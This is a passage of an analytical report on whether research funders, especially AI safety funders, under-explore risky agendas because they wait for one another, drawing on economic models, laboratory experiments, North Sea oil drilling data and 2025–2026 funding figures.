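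Suppose a pilot study is worth its cost only if the research agenda has more than a 1/3 chance of being good. Two funders each put that chance at 25% and commission a confidential review that is right 70% of the time. A favourable review raises a funder's estimate to 44%. If both reviews are favourable, both funders may run the pilot at once when one pilot would have been enough. If only one is favourable, the funder that received it may go ahead, although the two reviews together would have left the estimate at 25%, too low to justify the pilot.

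If the funders instead start at 15%, a favourable review raises a funder's belief only to 29%, so neither runs the pilot even if both reviews are favourable. If they had shared their reviews, they would have put the chance at 49%. In the oil model, waiting makes this worse, because each firm takes the other's inactivity as a sign of a poor survey. Both can become too pessimistic to drill, even though their two surveys together indicate that a well would be profitable.

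Hendricks and Kovenock conclude that too little drilling is an important problem in practice, since most tracts contain no oil and firms usually start out pessimistic. Speculative research agendas probably resemble those tracts more than a promising oil field. Bargaining over who drills first can eliminate the shortfall if one firm clearly holds the right to drill second. It does not eliminate excessive drilling, because a firm hoping to buy its neighbour's lease cheaply has a reason to withhold what it knows.

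### When one optimist can act for everyone

The most serious case for restraint arises when exploring could itself do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All members want what is best for the group, but each estimates the action's value with some error and acts if that estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one sufficiently optimistic member is enough to cause the harm. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done so but had not.

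The chance that at least one funder makes a mistake grows quickly with the number of funders. Suppose their errors are normally distributed and the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the error. A single funder then misjudges the action as beneficial 16% of the time. With five funders, the chance that at least one does so is 58%. The funders in this calculation are neither selfish nor biased on average, so shared goals do not prevent such mistakes.

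Each member can protect the group by asking what its estimate would mean if it were the highest, since only then does its decision change the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of possible actions vary as widely as the errors in estimating them, each member of a group of two should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. They also suggest that members share information and deliberate together, though this may not be safe if the information is itself dangerous.

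The reverse problem arises when any member can block an action. If a fund requires all five members to approve a grant, and the grant would do as much good as the earlier action did harm, at least one member will wrongly veto it 58% of the time. Giving every funder a veto would therefore replace the error of taking harmful actions with the error of blocking good ones.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that historical experience does not clearly support their principle of conformity, which tells group members to hold back from acting or vetoing alone. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. The lack of clear support is a reason to apply the principle narrowly. In most research, an over-optimistic funder wastes its own money, and everyone else learns from the failure. Its optimism can even help the group. In the five-funder example, nobody explores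 an agenda that all consider 10% likely to be good, although the group would gain if somebody did. If one funder puts the chance at 16%, it explores for about eight months before reaching its own cut-off, and the others get the results without paying for them.

This benefit depends on the exploration not harming others. Research on how to break AI systems' safeguards, for example, may help attackers as well as the people who repair those safeguards. Funders considering such work should care how many others have declined to fund it. Another funder can reasonably step in if the others expected someone else to pay, but if they thought the work dangerous, their refusals are evidence against it. An outsider may not be able to tell which reason they had.

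### Why free-riding alone does not justify more risky funding

Free-riding is likely to outweigh racing when funders value their own returns much more than one another's, everyone can use the results, and an agenda looks unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did. Racing is likely to be stronger when funders lose a lot by coming second and most of the winner's gain comes at the losers' expense. The unilateralist's curse matters most when the work could do lasting harm and many parties can start it without anyone else's consent.

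Even where free-riding is the main problem, it justifies extra exploration only for some agendas. In the five-funder example, these are the agendas with a 4% to 31% chance of being good. Selfish funders already explore agendas above that range at full speed, and even a perfectly cooperative group would not explore those below it. A general subsidy for risky work would therefore go partly to agendas that need no help or that nobody should fund.

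The range also shrinks as funders come to share goals. At α = 0.5, the funders neglect only agendas with a 4.3% to 6.7% chance of being good. A funder would have to ask the others what they believe about an unfunded agenda, and whether they would pay for it if nobody else did, to find out whether it falls within the range.

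## What have laboratory experiments and field studies found?

Funders may explore too little because they are free-riding, or because they dislike risk or underestimate the value of information. The last two causes would reduce exploration even if funders had nobody to learn from, so the most useful studies compare people who can learn from others' results with people who cannot. Students in laboratory experiments explore less when they can learn from others, and oil companies appear to do the same. The size of the effect is much less certain. In one experiment, students worked harder when their partners could see their effort, although theory predicts the opposite.

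### Undervaluing information

People often explore too little even when they act alone. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) reviews several experiments with single players. Hudja and Woods gave participants the decisive-breakthrough problem and found that they tended to explore less than is optimal in theory. C. M. Anderson found too little exploration in a related problem, although participants were willing to pay more than predicted for perfect information. Anderson attributes this partly to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown.

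In *Be My Guinea Pig*, an early version of a 2016 article, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) separate this tendency from free-riding. They had 52 students play 20 two-period rounds in changing pairs. The risky option was three draws from an urn of red and blue balls in an unknown proportion, with $5 for each red ball. The safe option paid $4, $8 or $12, depending on the player. Three draws are worth $7.50 on average if every proportion is equally likely, so a player with a safe option of $8 gave up an average of 50 cents by exploring in the first period, but learned something about the urn before choosing again.

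A player with a safe option of $8 should free-ride when the partner's safe option is $4, because that partner will explore anyway, but should explore when the partner's is $12, because that partner will not. In the experiment, $8 players explored 22% of the time with a $4 partner and 47% of the time with a $12 partner, so they evidently considered whether the partner would explore. But they also failed to explore in more than half of the cases where the partner was unlikely to, which free-riding cannot explain.

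This second mistake cost an $8 player little money, since the two choices were worth nearly the same to that player. Hoelzemann and Klein add that participants did not know how likely each mix of balls was, so ambiguity aversion may partly explain the mistake. In their own experiment, they tell participants the odds.

### Pairs and threes facing the same unknown

Hoelzemann and Klein turned the model of Keller and colleagues into a computer game. In 2017, 100 participants at a university in Sydney each played six games in groups of two or three. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average. The safe option paid 10 experimental dollars a second. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 at random moments, about once every 100 seconds. Players could see one another's choices and payoffs.

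In half the groups, the players' risky options were either all good or all bad. In the other half, each player's option was good or bad independently, so players could learn nothing useful from each other's results. Hoelzemann and Klein generated the random events in advance and used the same ones for both kinds of group.

| Average result | Linked pairs | Independent pairs | Linked threes | Independent threes |
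|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent exploring | 59.4% | 81.8% | 53.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, at beliefs where theory predicts free-riding | 50.5% | 77.6% | 51.0% | 77.9% |
| The same, at more optimistic beliefs | 67.5% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Share of time with exactly one player exploring | 63.4% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 8.0% |
| Switches between options, per player and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

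Much of the gap in the first row is mechanical, so it is weaker evidence of free-riding than it looks. With these payoffs, a lone player should stop exploring when the belief falls to 23%, which takes about two minutes without a success. Linked players who all explore reach that point in one minute if there are two of them and 40 seconds if there are three. They then spend the rest of the game on the safe option, which lowers their average. Given the random events in the six games, players who all explored until 23% and then stopped would have spent 61% of the time exploring in linked pairs and 82% in independent ones. The actual figures are close to these, so the overall averages cannot show whether anyone held back before the cut-off.

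Hoelzemann and Klein compare linked and independent players at the same beliefs, so faster learning cannot explain a difference between them. At beliefs between 23% and about 34% (36% in groups of three), a player with no one to learn from should explore, while a player with partners may do better to wait for their results. In this range, linked players explored about half the time and independent players more than three-quarters of the time.

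However, linked players also explored less at more optimistic beliefs, where exploring is the best choice whatever the others do. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have tried to free-ride only when it was advantageous but misjudged the current belief, which the screen did not show. If so, the difference between linked and independent groups should still be larger in the range of beliefs where free-riding is advantageous. The difference was statistically significantly larger in that range for pairs, but not for groups of three. The evidence that players free-rode for strategic reasons is therefore stronger for pairs.

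Linked players also divided the exploration among themselves. If the members of a pair each explored 59% of the time and chose independently, exactly one of them would be exploring about 48% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, and players switched roles often. This resembles the Markov equilibria with turn-taking, not the best equilibrium of the game, in which all players explore at once because they expect everyone to stop if one of them does.

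The experiment was a weak test of whether people can sustain such a threat. Participants could not talk to one another, so they had no way to announce a rule. They also had little to gain from finding a better one, because in theory the best equilibrium earned each member of a pair only about ten Australian cents more per game than taking turns. Funders with millions of dollars at stake would have more reason to look for a better rule, and they could discuss it first.

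Despite the free-riding, players gained from having partners. Average earnings per game were 1,236 experimental dollars in linked pairs and 1,031 in independent pairs. In groups of three, they were 1,420 when the players were linked and 981 when they were independent. Eye tracking showed that players in linked pairs directed 39% of their glances at their partner's results, compared with 14% in independent pairs, so participants seem to have understood when those results mattered.

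The theory was least accurate below the lone player's cut-off, where it predicts no exploration. Only two of the six games lasted long enough to test this. In those games, linked pairs explored about half the time and independent pairs about two-thirds of the time. Generosity cannot be the main reason, because in independent pairs one player's exploration did not help the other. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment by O. Kwon with a similar result. Groups kept exploring at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory predicts and produced more information than individuals did. The laboratory results therefore fit poorly with the prediction that extra players add nothing to total exploration.

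### Teams that share the gains

In those experiments, a success paid only the player who had it. Brütt instead studies teams in which a breakthrough pays everyone, as in the common project described earlier. The experiment took place online in 2020 with 384 students from the University of Amsterdam's participant pool.

Two partners worked on a project that had a 50% chance of being good. In each of two stages, each partner had a budget of €2 and chose an effort level from 0% to 100%. If the project was good, the chance of a breakthrough in a stage equalled the partners' average effort. A breakthrough paid each partner €13 and ended the project. The cost of effort rose with its square, so 50% effort cost €0.50 and 100% effort cost €2. In some sessions but not in others, partners saw each other's first-stage effort before the second stage.

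Theory predicts less early effort when partners can see it, because seeing high effort fail would discourage them later. The students did the opposite.

| | Predicted first-stage effort | Actual first-stage effort | Predicted second-stage effort | Actual second-stage effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Effort visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |

Making effort visible raised it by 9.5 percentage points in the first stage. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Inexperience does not seem to explain the result, because the difference was slightly larger in the last 15 of the 30 rounds. In further sessions, the two partners worked on separate projects, so one partner's failure gave the other no information about their own project. Effort was again higher when it was visible (57%) than when it was hidden (50%). Working on the same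 project also raised early effort, although theory predicts the opposite.

The students were aware of the problem. When they saw high effort fail, they became more pessimistic, worked less in the second stage, and expected their partners to do the same. They did not reward or punish each other between the two stages. Brütt thinks they were setting an example. Each student changed partners every round within a fixed group of six, and those who had seen high effort in earlier rounds tended to work harder later. Effort also varied less within groups that could see it, as one would expect if the groups had formed a norm, though Brütt did not measure norms directly.

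Brütt concludes that teams largely overcome free-riding. The figures support this for the first stage, but the students mostly explored earlier than predicted and discovered about as much overall. With the average efforts in the table, a team with visible effort would find a good project about 79% of the time (71% in the first stage, plus 27% of the remaining 29%), the same as with the predicted efforts. With hidden effort, the chance is 74% for the actual efforts and 77% for the predicted ones.

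High early effort is not clearly efficient here either. Brütt treats 100% effort in the first stage as efficient. It finds every good project and costs each partner €2. But two partners could also find every good project by making 25% effort first and 100% only if that failed, at an average cost of €1.88 each. The experiment is good evidence that visibility need not discourage effort, but much weaker evidence that teams reach the efficient outcome.

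### Drilling beside a rival

Oil exploration provides the best field evidence in this literature because each well is an experiment with a known location and date. As in Hendricks and Kovenock's model, a company can drill now or wait for a neighbour's result.

Hendricks and Porter studied such decisions in *The timing and incidence of exploratory drilling on offshore wildcat tracts* (1996), using data on thousands of federal tracts off Texas and Louisiana whose drilling rights the government sold between 1954 and 1990. A company loses its lease if it does not drill in time. Hendricks and Porter model the decision as a war of attrition, in which each company waits in the hope that another will drill first. The probability of drilling rises sharply when a lease is close to expiry, according to Hodgson's summary of their findings in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration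 in the UK Oil Industry* (2024).

People leave many things until a deadline, so this pattern alone does not prove that companies were waiting for one another. Hendricks and Kovenock also note that between 1954 and 1970, companies in the same region let 308 leases, or 29% of those studied, expire without drilling a well, after paying an average of $800,000 for each in 1972 dollars. Oil and gas prices were fairly stable at the time, so companies had little reason to wait for a better price. Hendricks and Kovenock infer that undrilled leases were valuable partly because companies might learn something from their neighbours' wells. Some companies may have given up after seeing dry wells nearby, but they too would have been learning from others.

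Neighbours can also give a company a reason to drill sooner. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, notes that companies in the Gulf of Mexico provide one another with information but also impose costs on one another when they extract oil. If two of them share a reservoir, each may want to pump before the other does. Drilling dates there therefore reflect both the incentive to wait for information and the incentive to hurry. Britain avoids most of this problem by requiring companies to split the profits from a shared field, so the North Sea is a cleaner test of whether companies wait for information.

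### Estimating the cost of waiting in the North Sea

Hodgson uses records of all exploration wells drilled in the main oil-producing part of the British North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government divided the sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and licensed them to companies, 73 of which ran at least one block. A company's well results were usually confidential for five years, but information could still leak through shared contractors and employees, or through visible activity around a successful well.

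These records show only what companies did under the existing rules. To estimate what they would have done under other rules, Hodgson builds a structural model, a mathematical description of how companies choose, and uses the data to estimate its unknown quantities, such as drilling costs. The estimation has four main steps.

1. Hodgson estimates how closely results at different distances resemble each other. The chances of success on two neighbouring blocks have a correlation of 0.47, and the connection largely disappears three blocks away. This determines how a company should revise its beliefs after each well.
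2. The next step is to estimate how often companies drill, given their beliefs, the oil price and who holds the nearby blocks. Companies respond more to their own results than to rivals', which indicates how many of the rivals' results they see. Suppose a company's own success, compared with a failure, raises its chance of drilling nearby by 3 percentage points, and a rival's success raises it by 1.9. The company is then behaving as if it saw about 64% of rivals' results. Hodgson's estimate for the whole industry is 64%.
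3. Hodgson looks for the costs that would make this behaviour profitable. The estimate for an average exploration well is $36 million, compared with $21 million in separate spending records.
4. Finally, Hodgson changes one feature of the model, works out what companies would then choose, and simulates the 26 years of exploration 40 times.

The next table shows the main simulations. Surplus is oil revenue minus the costs of exploration and production, in billions of 2015 dollars. The last column discounts future amounts back to 1964 at about 10% a year.

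| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus | Discounted surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| No incentive to wait for rivals | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| All results visible, companies' drilling rules unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
| All results visible, companies adjust | 1,557 | 37 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| Companies maximise their joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

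Hodgson simulates companies that each believe no rival will ever drill again and no hidden result will ever become public, although rivals continue to drill. Removing the incentive to free-ride in this way brings exploration forward by about a year and a half and raises surplus by 52%. The number of wells rises by only 8%, so most of the gain comes from finding and developing oil sooner. The simulation measures the size of the problem, but no policy could directly create these conditions.

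The third row isolates the benefit of sharing results. If companies saw every result but drilled as though they still expected to see only 64% of them, they would waste fewer wells, and surplus would rise by about 24%. In the fourth row, companies expect to see every result, so they wait for one another more, and the whole gain disappears. Surplus is slightly lower than under the actual rules, but the difference is small enough to be simulation noise.

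Hodgson also simulates different periods of confidentiality. Immediate publication raises discounted surplus by 28% compared with the actual five years, the most of any period tested. Surplus has a second, lower peak at seven and a half years. With immediate publication, companies drill about 2.5% fewer wells but develop 11.6% more blocks per well. With longer secrecy, companies have less reason to wait but waste more wells on areas that a rival already knows to be poor. Beyond seven and a half years, the extra waste outweighs the benefit of less waiting.

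The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with the table. Immediate publication and "all results visible, companies adjust" appear to describe the same situation, yet discounted surplus is $6.9 billion in one and $4.7 billion in the other. The gap is too large to be noise, and Hodgson does not explain it. The simulations support the idea that sharing has both a benefit and a drawback, but they are a poor guide to how long results should stay secret.

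Another way to reduce free-riding is to give each company blocks that are close together, so that it gains more from its own wells and less from its neighbours'. In Hodgson's simulation, this clustering raises discounted surplus by 4%, which is less than the margin of error. The published results for clustering also match those of an unrelated simulation about oil prices in every digit, so one set is probably a copying error. Clustering may still help, since in the drilling records companies explored more where they held more of the surrounding blocks.

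Hodgson also cites two studies in which companies were learning how to drill rather than where, which is closer to choosing a research method. Steck (2018) found substantial free-riding among companies that were unsure how best to carry out hydraulic fracturing. Covert (2015) found that companies did not actively experiment with fracturing methods even when they were unsure which was best. As in the laboratory, companies may explore too little for reasons other than free-riding.

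### Drug development and academic science

The same problem could arise in drug development. Brütt cites an estimate that only 13.8% of programmes end in approval by the US regulator, and companies can learn from each other's failed trials of similar compounds. Hodgson suggests applying the oil model to this case, with the chemical similarity of two molecules corresponding to the distance between two wells. Rules on when companies must disclose trial results would correspond to the confidentiality period.

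Research on these fields has mostly examined the opposite danger, that ownership of a discovery prevents others from building on it. Hodgson cites work by Heidi Williams on the human genome and by Fiona Murray and colleagues on openness in academic research, and remarks that there is little empirical work on whether weaker property rights encourage free-riding. Researchers can study follow-on research by counting the papers or products that build on a discovery, but to study free-riding they would need to know which trials a company postponed because it expected a rival to run them, and companies rarely record that.

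### Can students and oil companies stand in for funders?

The laboratory and field evidence make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The students knew the odds, and researchers could pair some of them with partners who had nothing useful to teach, but the students played for small sums over a few minutes or hours. The oil companies were professionals risking tens of millions of dollars on each well. Both groups seem to hold back when they can learn from others, so the behaviour probably doesn't come only from inexperience or trivial stakes. Philanthropic funders are unlikely to be entirely immune to it.

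The size of the effect is much harder to apply to funders. An oil company has no reason to care about a rival's profits, and it may keep results secret because they could help it win future licences. Foundations often want the same outcome and have less to lose by sharing. As the last section showed, even a modest concern for one another's returns removes much of the free-riding, so the 52% from the North Sea would probably be too high for funders with similar goals. But funders may have more reason to wait in other respects. An oil company keeps the profit from its own discovery, and it loses its licence if it waits too long. A foundation that pays for a successful safety method may earn nothing from it, and it can usually postpone a grant without penalty.

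Brütt's teams are probably the closest match to a handful of foundations, because everyone gained from a success and partners came from a small group whose members met repeatedly. If funders behave as the students did, a foundation that visibly backs an untried agenda may lead others to contribute more. But the students had 30 rounds to learn what others did, with feedback after each. Funders might see only a few agendas succeed or fail in a decade, so a norm has much less chance to form. Unlike the students, funders can also talk to one another, which may matter more than anything the experiments varied.

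Funders also lack the known odds that made the experiments easy to interpret. Hoelzemann and Klein could identify free-riding because they knew what each player ought to believe and could compare players with similar ones who had nothing to learn from their partners. Two foundations may read the same disappointing report and draw different conclusions, and nobody can observe how either would have acted without the other. A change in one funder's spending after another announces a grant or publishes a result would be better evidence of free-riding than low spending alone, especially if the two had not planned the change together.

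## Do AI safety funders wait for one another?

Some AI safety funders probably do wait for one another. The evidence that they wait for others to pay is better than the evidence that they wait for others' results, but nobody has measured either. Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the money, so it has few others to wait for, and it reports that its main constraint is staff time. Free-riding is more plausible among the smaller funders, and for research that Coefficient does not want to support.

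### Who pays for AI safety research

The November 2026 edition of *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest published by the funding platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The 2025 figure adds up the public grant lists of two of its funds |
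| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate that includes biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly other donors' money, given on Longview's advice |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that includes animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Money it plans to "mobilize", from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main yearly round |
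| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its first round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimates, since the fund publishes no yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 17 | 53 | Several small programmes, some of them new |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | Some money appears twice |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, works in about a dozen fields, mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Using $351 million instead of the table's $409 million would lower its share of the 2025 total from 72% to 69%.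 Commitments can also cover several years of spending, and those for 2026 include $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, are harder to check. In June 2026, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Only part of this programme concerns AI model safety, which OpenAI describes as independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Longview reported directing over $50 million in 2025, but a staff member later put the total at over $60 million, and a job advertisement put it at over $75 million for all of its causes.

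The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety research and government funding. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose other backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, the government research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which gives universities about $1.5 million per award for work on interpretability, control and robustness.

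### One large funder and many small ones

By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The effective number of funders, a measure of concentration equal to one divided by the sum of the squared shares, rises from 1.8 to 3.0. Funding from the thirteen funders in 2026 is therefore about as concentrated as it would be among three equal ones.

These numbers depend heavily on money that funders have not yet spent. Without the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62% and the effective number of funders would be 2.4. Coefficient's share would rise from 54% to 56% if its total included Moskovitz's contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons.

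A dominant funder weakens free-riding because it captures most of the benefit of a discovery, as in the earlier example where one funder held three of the five budgets. In the same model, suppose the field had five budgets in 2025 and Coefficient held 72% of them. Exploring alone from a belief of 25%, Coefficient would miss 18% of good agendas, compared with 14% if the whole field cooperated. By 2026, the field has 3.3 times as much money and Coefficient holds 54% of it. Coefficient alone would then miss 8% of good agendas, compared with 4% for a cooperating field.

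More money makes both the leader and a cooperating field explore for longer, because a success improves the return on a larger sum. But the leader goes from missing 1.3 times as many good agendas as a cooperating field to missing 1.8 times as many. This ratio is more informative than the percentages, because the calculation assumes that one successful agenda could use all the field's money well, which is doubtful at this scale.

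Coefficient's size does not help an agenda that Coefficient has decided not to fund. Without Coefficient, the effective number of funders is 4.1 in 2025 and 5.5 in 2026, close to the five equal funders in the main example, who abandoned good agendas half the time. *We need unhobbled donors* lists public movement-building and groups that represent workers or religious communities among the projects that large funders tend to avoid. A technical agenda is in the same position if Coefficient's staff think it is unpromising and a few smaller funders are more hopeful.

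Having more large funders could also change how Coefficient behaves. When it provided almost three-quarters of the money, it could assume that many of the projects it declined would get nothing. Now that several funders give $100 million or more a year, it can more reasonably hope that another funder will support them.

### How well do the models fit these funders?

In the basic model, every funder sees what the others spend and what they find, but AI safety funders see only part of this. Manifund publishes all its grants, but Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Schmidt Sciences has not yet named the winners of its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals. Longview reports on its private funds only to their donors, and says this lets the funds support riskier or confidential projects. Some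 of the riskiest grants may therefore be the hardest for other funders to learn from.

Grant lists also show who received money but not what the grants achieved. In the earlier models, hiding results in this way usually increases both exploration and repeated failures. Funders on Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026, can read all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. They can see one another's plans much better than funders who work separately, but they may not see the results of past grants.

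Because few results in AI safety are decisive, much of what a funder learns from another's grant is whether a team does good work. In August 2023, the research group Timaeus got its first funding, $143,000, from four Manifund regrantors, who each receive a budget to give away as they see fit. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) uses a $160 million grant to Resolution to value the original stake at $7.6 million, or 53 times what the regrantors gave.

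That figure measures what another funder later paid, and is weak evidence of whether the research made AI safer. A funder that treats follow-on grants as evidence of success is partly learning what other funders think. Still, when evidence arrives gradually, something like the encouragement effect is possible, because a promising small project can attract larger funders long before anyone knows whether its agenda works. Manifund makes this argument to donors, but the benefit it describes is that others will pay for the project to grow, whereas a pioneer in the bandit models hopes to learn from others' trials.

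Most of these funders share the goal of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which weakens free-riding in the model. But several have other uses for their money. Coefficient, for example, also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so it still gains if another donor pays for an AI safety project.

The same donors also finance several funds. In 2025, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only funder in the round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the 2026 main round, Tallinn provided $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also listed as funders of the first round of Lightcone Commons. A donor has no reason to free-ride on their own money in another fund, so there are fewer separate parties than the table suggests. There are also fewer independent opinions about which agendas deserve a trial, particularly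 because some of the same people evaluate grants for both funds.

### The giver's dilemma

The clearest account of donors waiting for each other comes from global health. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, Karnofsky (2014) imagines two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait.

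That year, a donor privately told GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, that it planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have put the maximum at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have received about $6.3 million in total, so the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until other donors met the target, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell settled on $6.8 million, halfway between those totals, so that donors would not be punished for sharing their plans.

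GiveWell also had to decide when Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, should announce its grants. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the year and then topped up each charity to its target, other donors' gifts would have replaced some of Good Ventures' money. Those donors would have had a reason to wait for Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures chose to announce the grants before most donors made their decisions.

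These donors were waiting for someone else to pay. They had all read GiveWell's evaluation, and another donor's gift would not have told them whether the treatment worked. An agreement about who pays how much is enough to solve this problem, as it was for the two funders whose pilot study was worth 15 to each. The charity in Karnofsky's example gets its money eventually, so the main harms are delay and secrecy. The harm could be greater for a speculative agenda, because it may not have even one donor willing to fill the whole gap.

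Some donors will give without waiting. Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes on advice from the economist S. Nageeb Ali mention research on the "warm glow" people get from contributing personally.

### Waiting to pay in AI safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both ask evaluators to rank the projects they would support, and funders then decide how much money to allocate through each evaluator. An evaluator who expects others to pay for a good project can rank it low and use the money for something else. Oliver Habryka, who helped build this process and runs Lightcone Commons, warns of this in Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He wants funders to decide after the evaluators, partly so they can check whether any evaluator is doing this.

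This is evidence that the incentive exists, but Habryka does not describe anyone acting on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund for four rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the process somewhat, but that others notice when they do.

The conditions that donors attach to their gifts are better evidence. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders provided another $10 million. Tallinn was evidently unwilling to pay for the round alone, or wanted to give the others a reason not to wait. Moskovitz offered about $5 million for the first round and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Moskovitz was waiting for results before giving more, but was also helping to pay for the round that would produce them, so this was not free-riding.

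### Do risky agendas lack a first funder?

If funders were waiting for one another's results, there should be agendas that interest several of them but that none will fund first. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a related complaint, that large funders are fairly good at writing second and third large cheques to proven organisations but worse at supporting new projects. The essay gives no count of such cases, and its author is less confident in the claims about existing funders than in the main argument.

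Funding for established organisations can look more widely shared than it is. FAR.AI, a research organisation founded in 2022, named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One grant from Coefficient, which Longterm Wiki (2026) lists at $28.7 million over three years, seems to account for most of the total. The other supporters backed a team that already had a published record. They may have been waiting for evidence or may just prefer good teams.

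Manifund gives several examples of projects whose first funding was a small grant. In 2023, Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for support. A regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for interpretability research, received its first $2,500 from regrantors and later won grants from several other funds.

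In these cases, larger funders joined only after someone else had gone first, as the theory predicts. But Manifund picked these examples because they turned out well, and the larger funders may not have known about the projects. Larger funders can also go first. Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, only after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $2 million.

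The Corrigibility Research Fund is dedicated to the search for a corrigible design, the speculative agenda in the earlier examples. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Together, these sums are about 0.01% of the 2026 total in the table, though other funders may support similar work under other names. Large funders may be waiting for someone to make progress, or may have concluded that the agenda will fail, and their grants so far would look the same in either case.

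### Funders that go first

Coefficient often pays for things that nobody has tried. Its $160 million for Resolution went to a new organisation, though one led by an experienced researcher, Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, twelve days after first speaking with him. Coefficient helped start Redwood Research, now a leading safety laboratory (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

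Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending quickly are also hard to reconcile with free-riding. It expects a wave of new donors and wants to build up organisations before those donors arrive, since hiring and planning take time. A funder that wanted others to pay would save its money and let the new donors build the field.

Coefficient's commitments nearly tripled in a year when the other funders' expected giving rose about fivefold. In the symmetric equilibrium of the bandit model, by contrast, each funder explores less when others join. This comparison is only suggestive, because much of Coefficient's new money goes to enlarging established teams, which is not exploration in the model's sense.

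Other funders make small grants quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve fast "Speculation Grants" from a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and decides in five days on average. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026, supports individuals and early-stage organisations and aims to give applicants an initial response within 21 days.

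BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which all concentrate on individuals and new projects, account for less than 2% of expected giving in 2026. That may be enough, because a first trial may cost tens of thousands of dollars and expanding a successful agenda a thousand times as much, so exploration could take a small share of the money even if funders cooperated perfectly. A more serious limitation is that many small grants pay for events, travel or career changes, which help funders find capable people but don't necessarily test new agendas.

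### Other explanations for too little exploration

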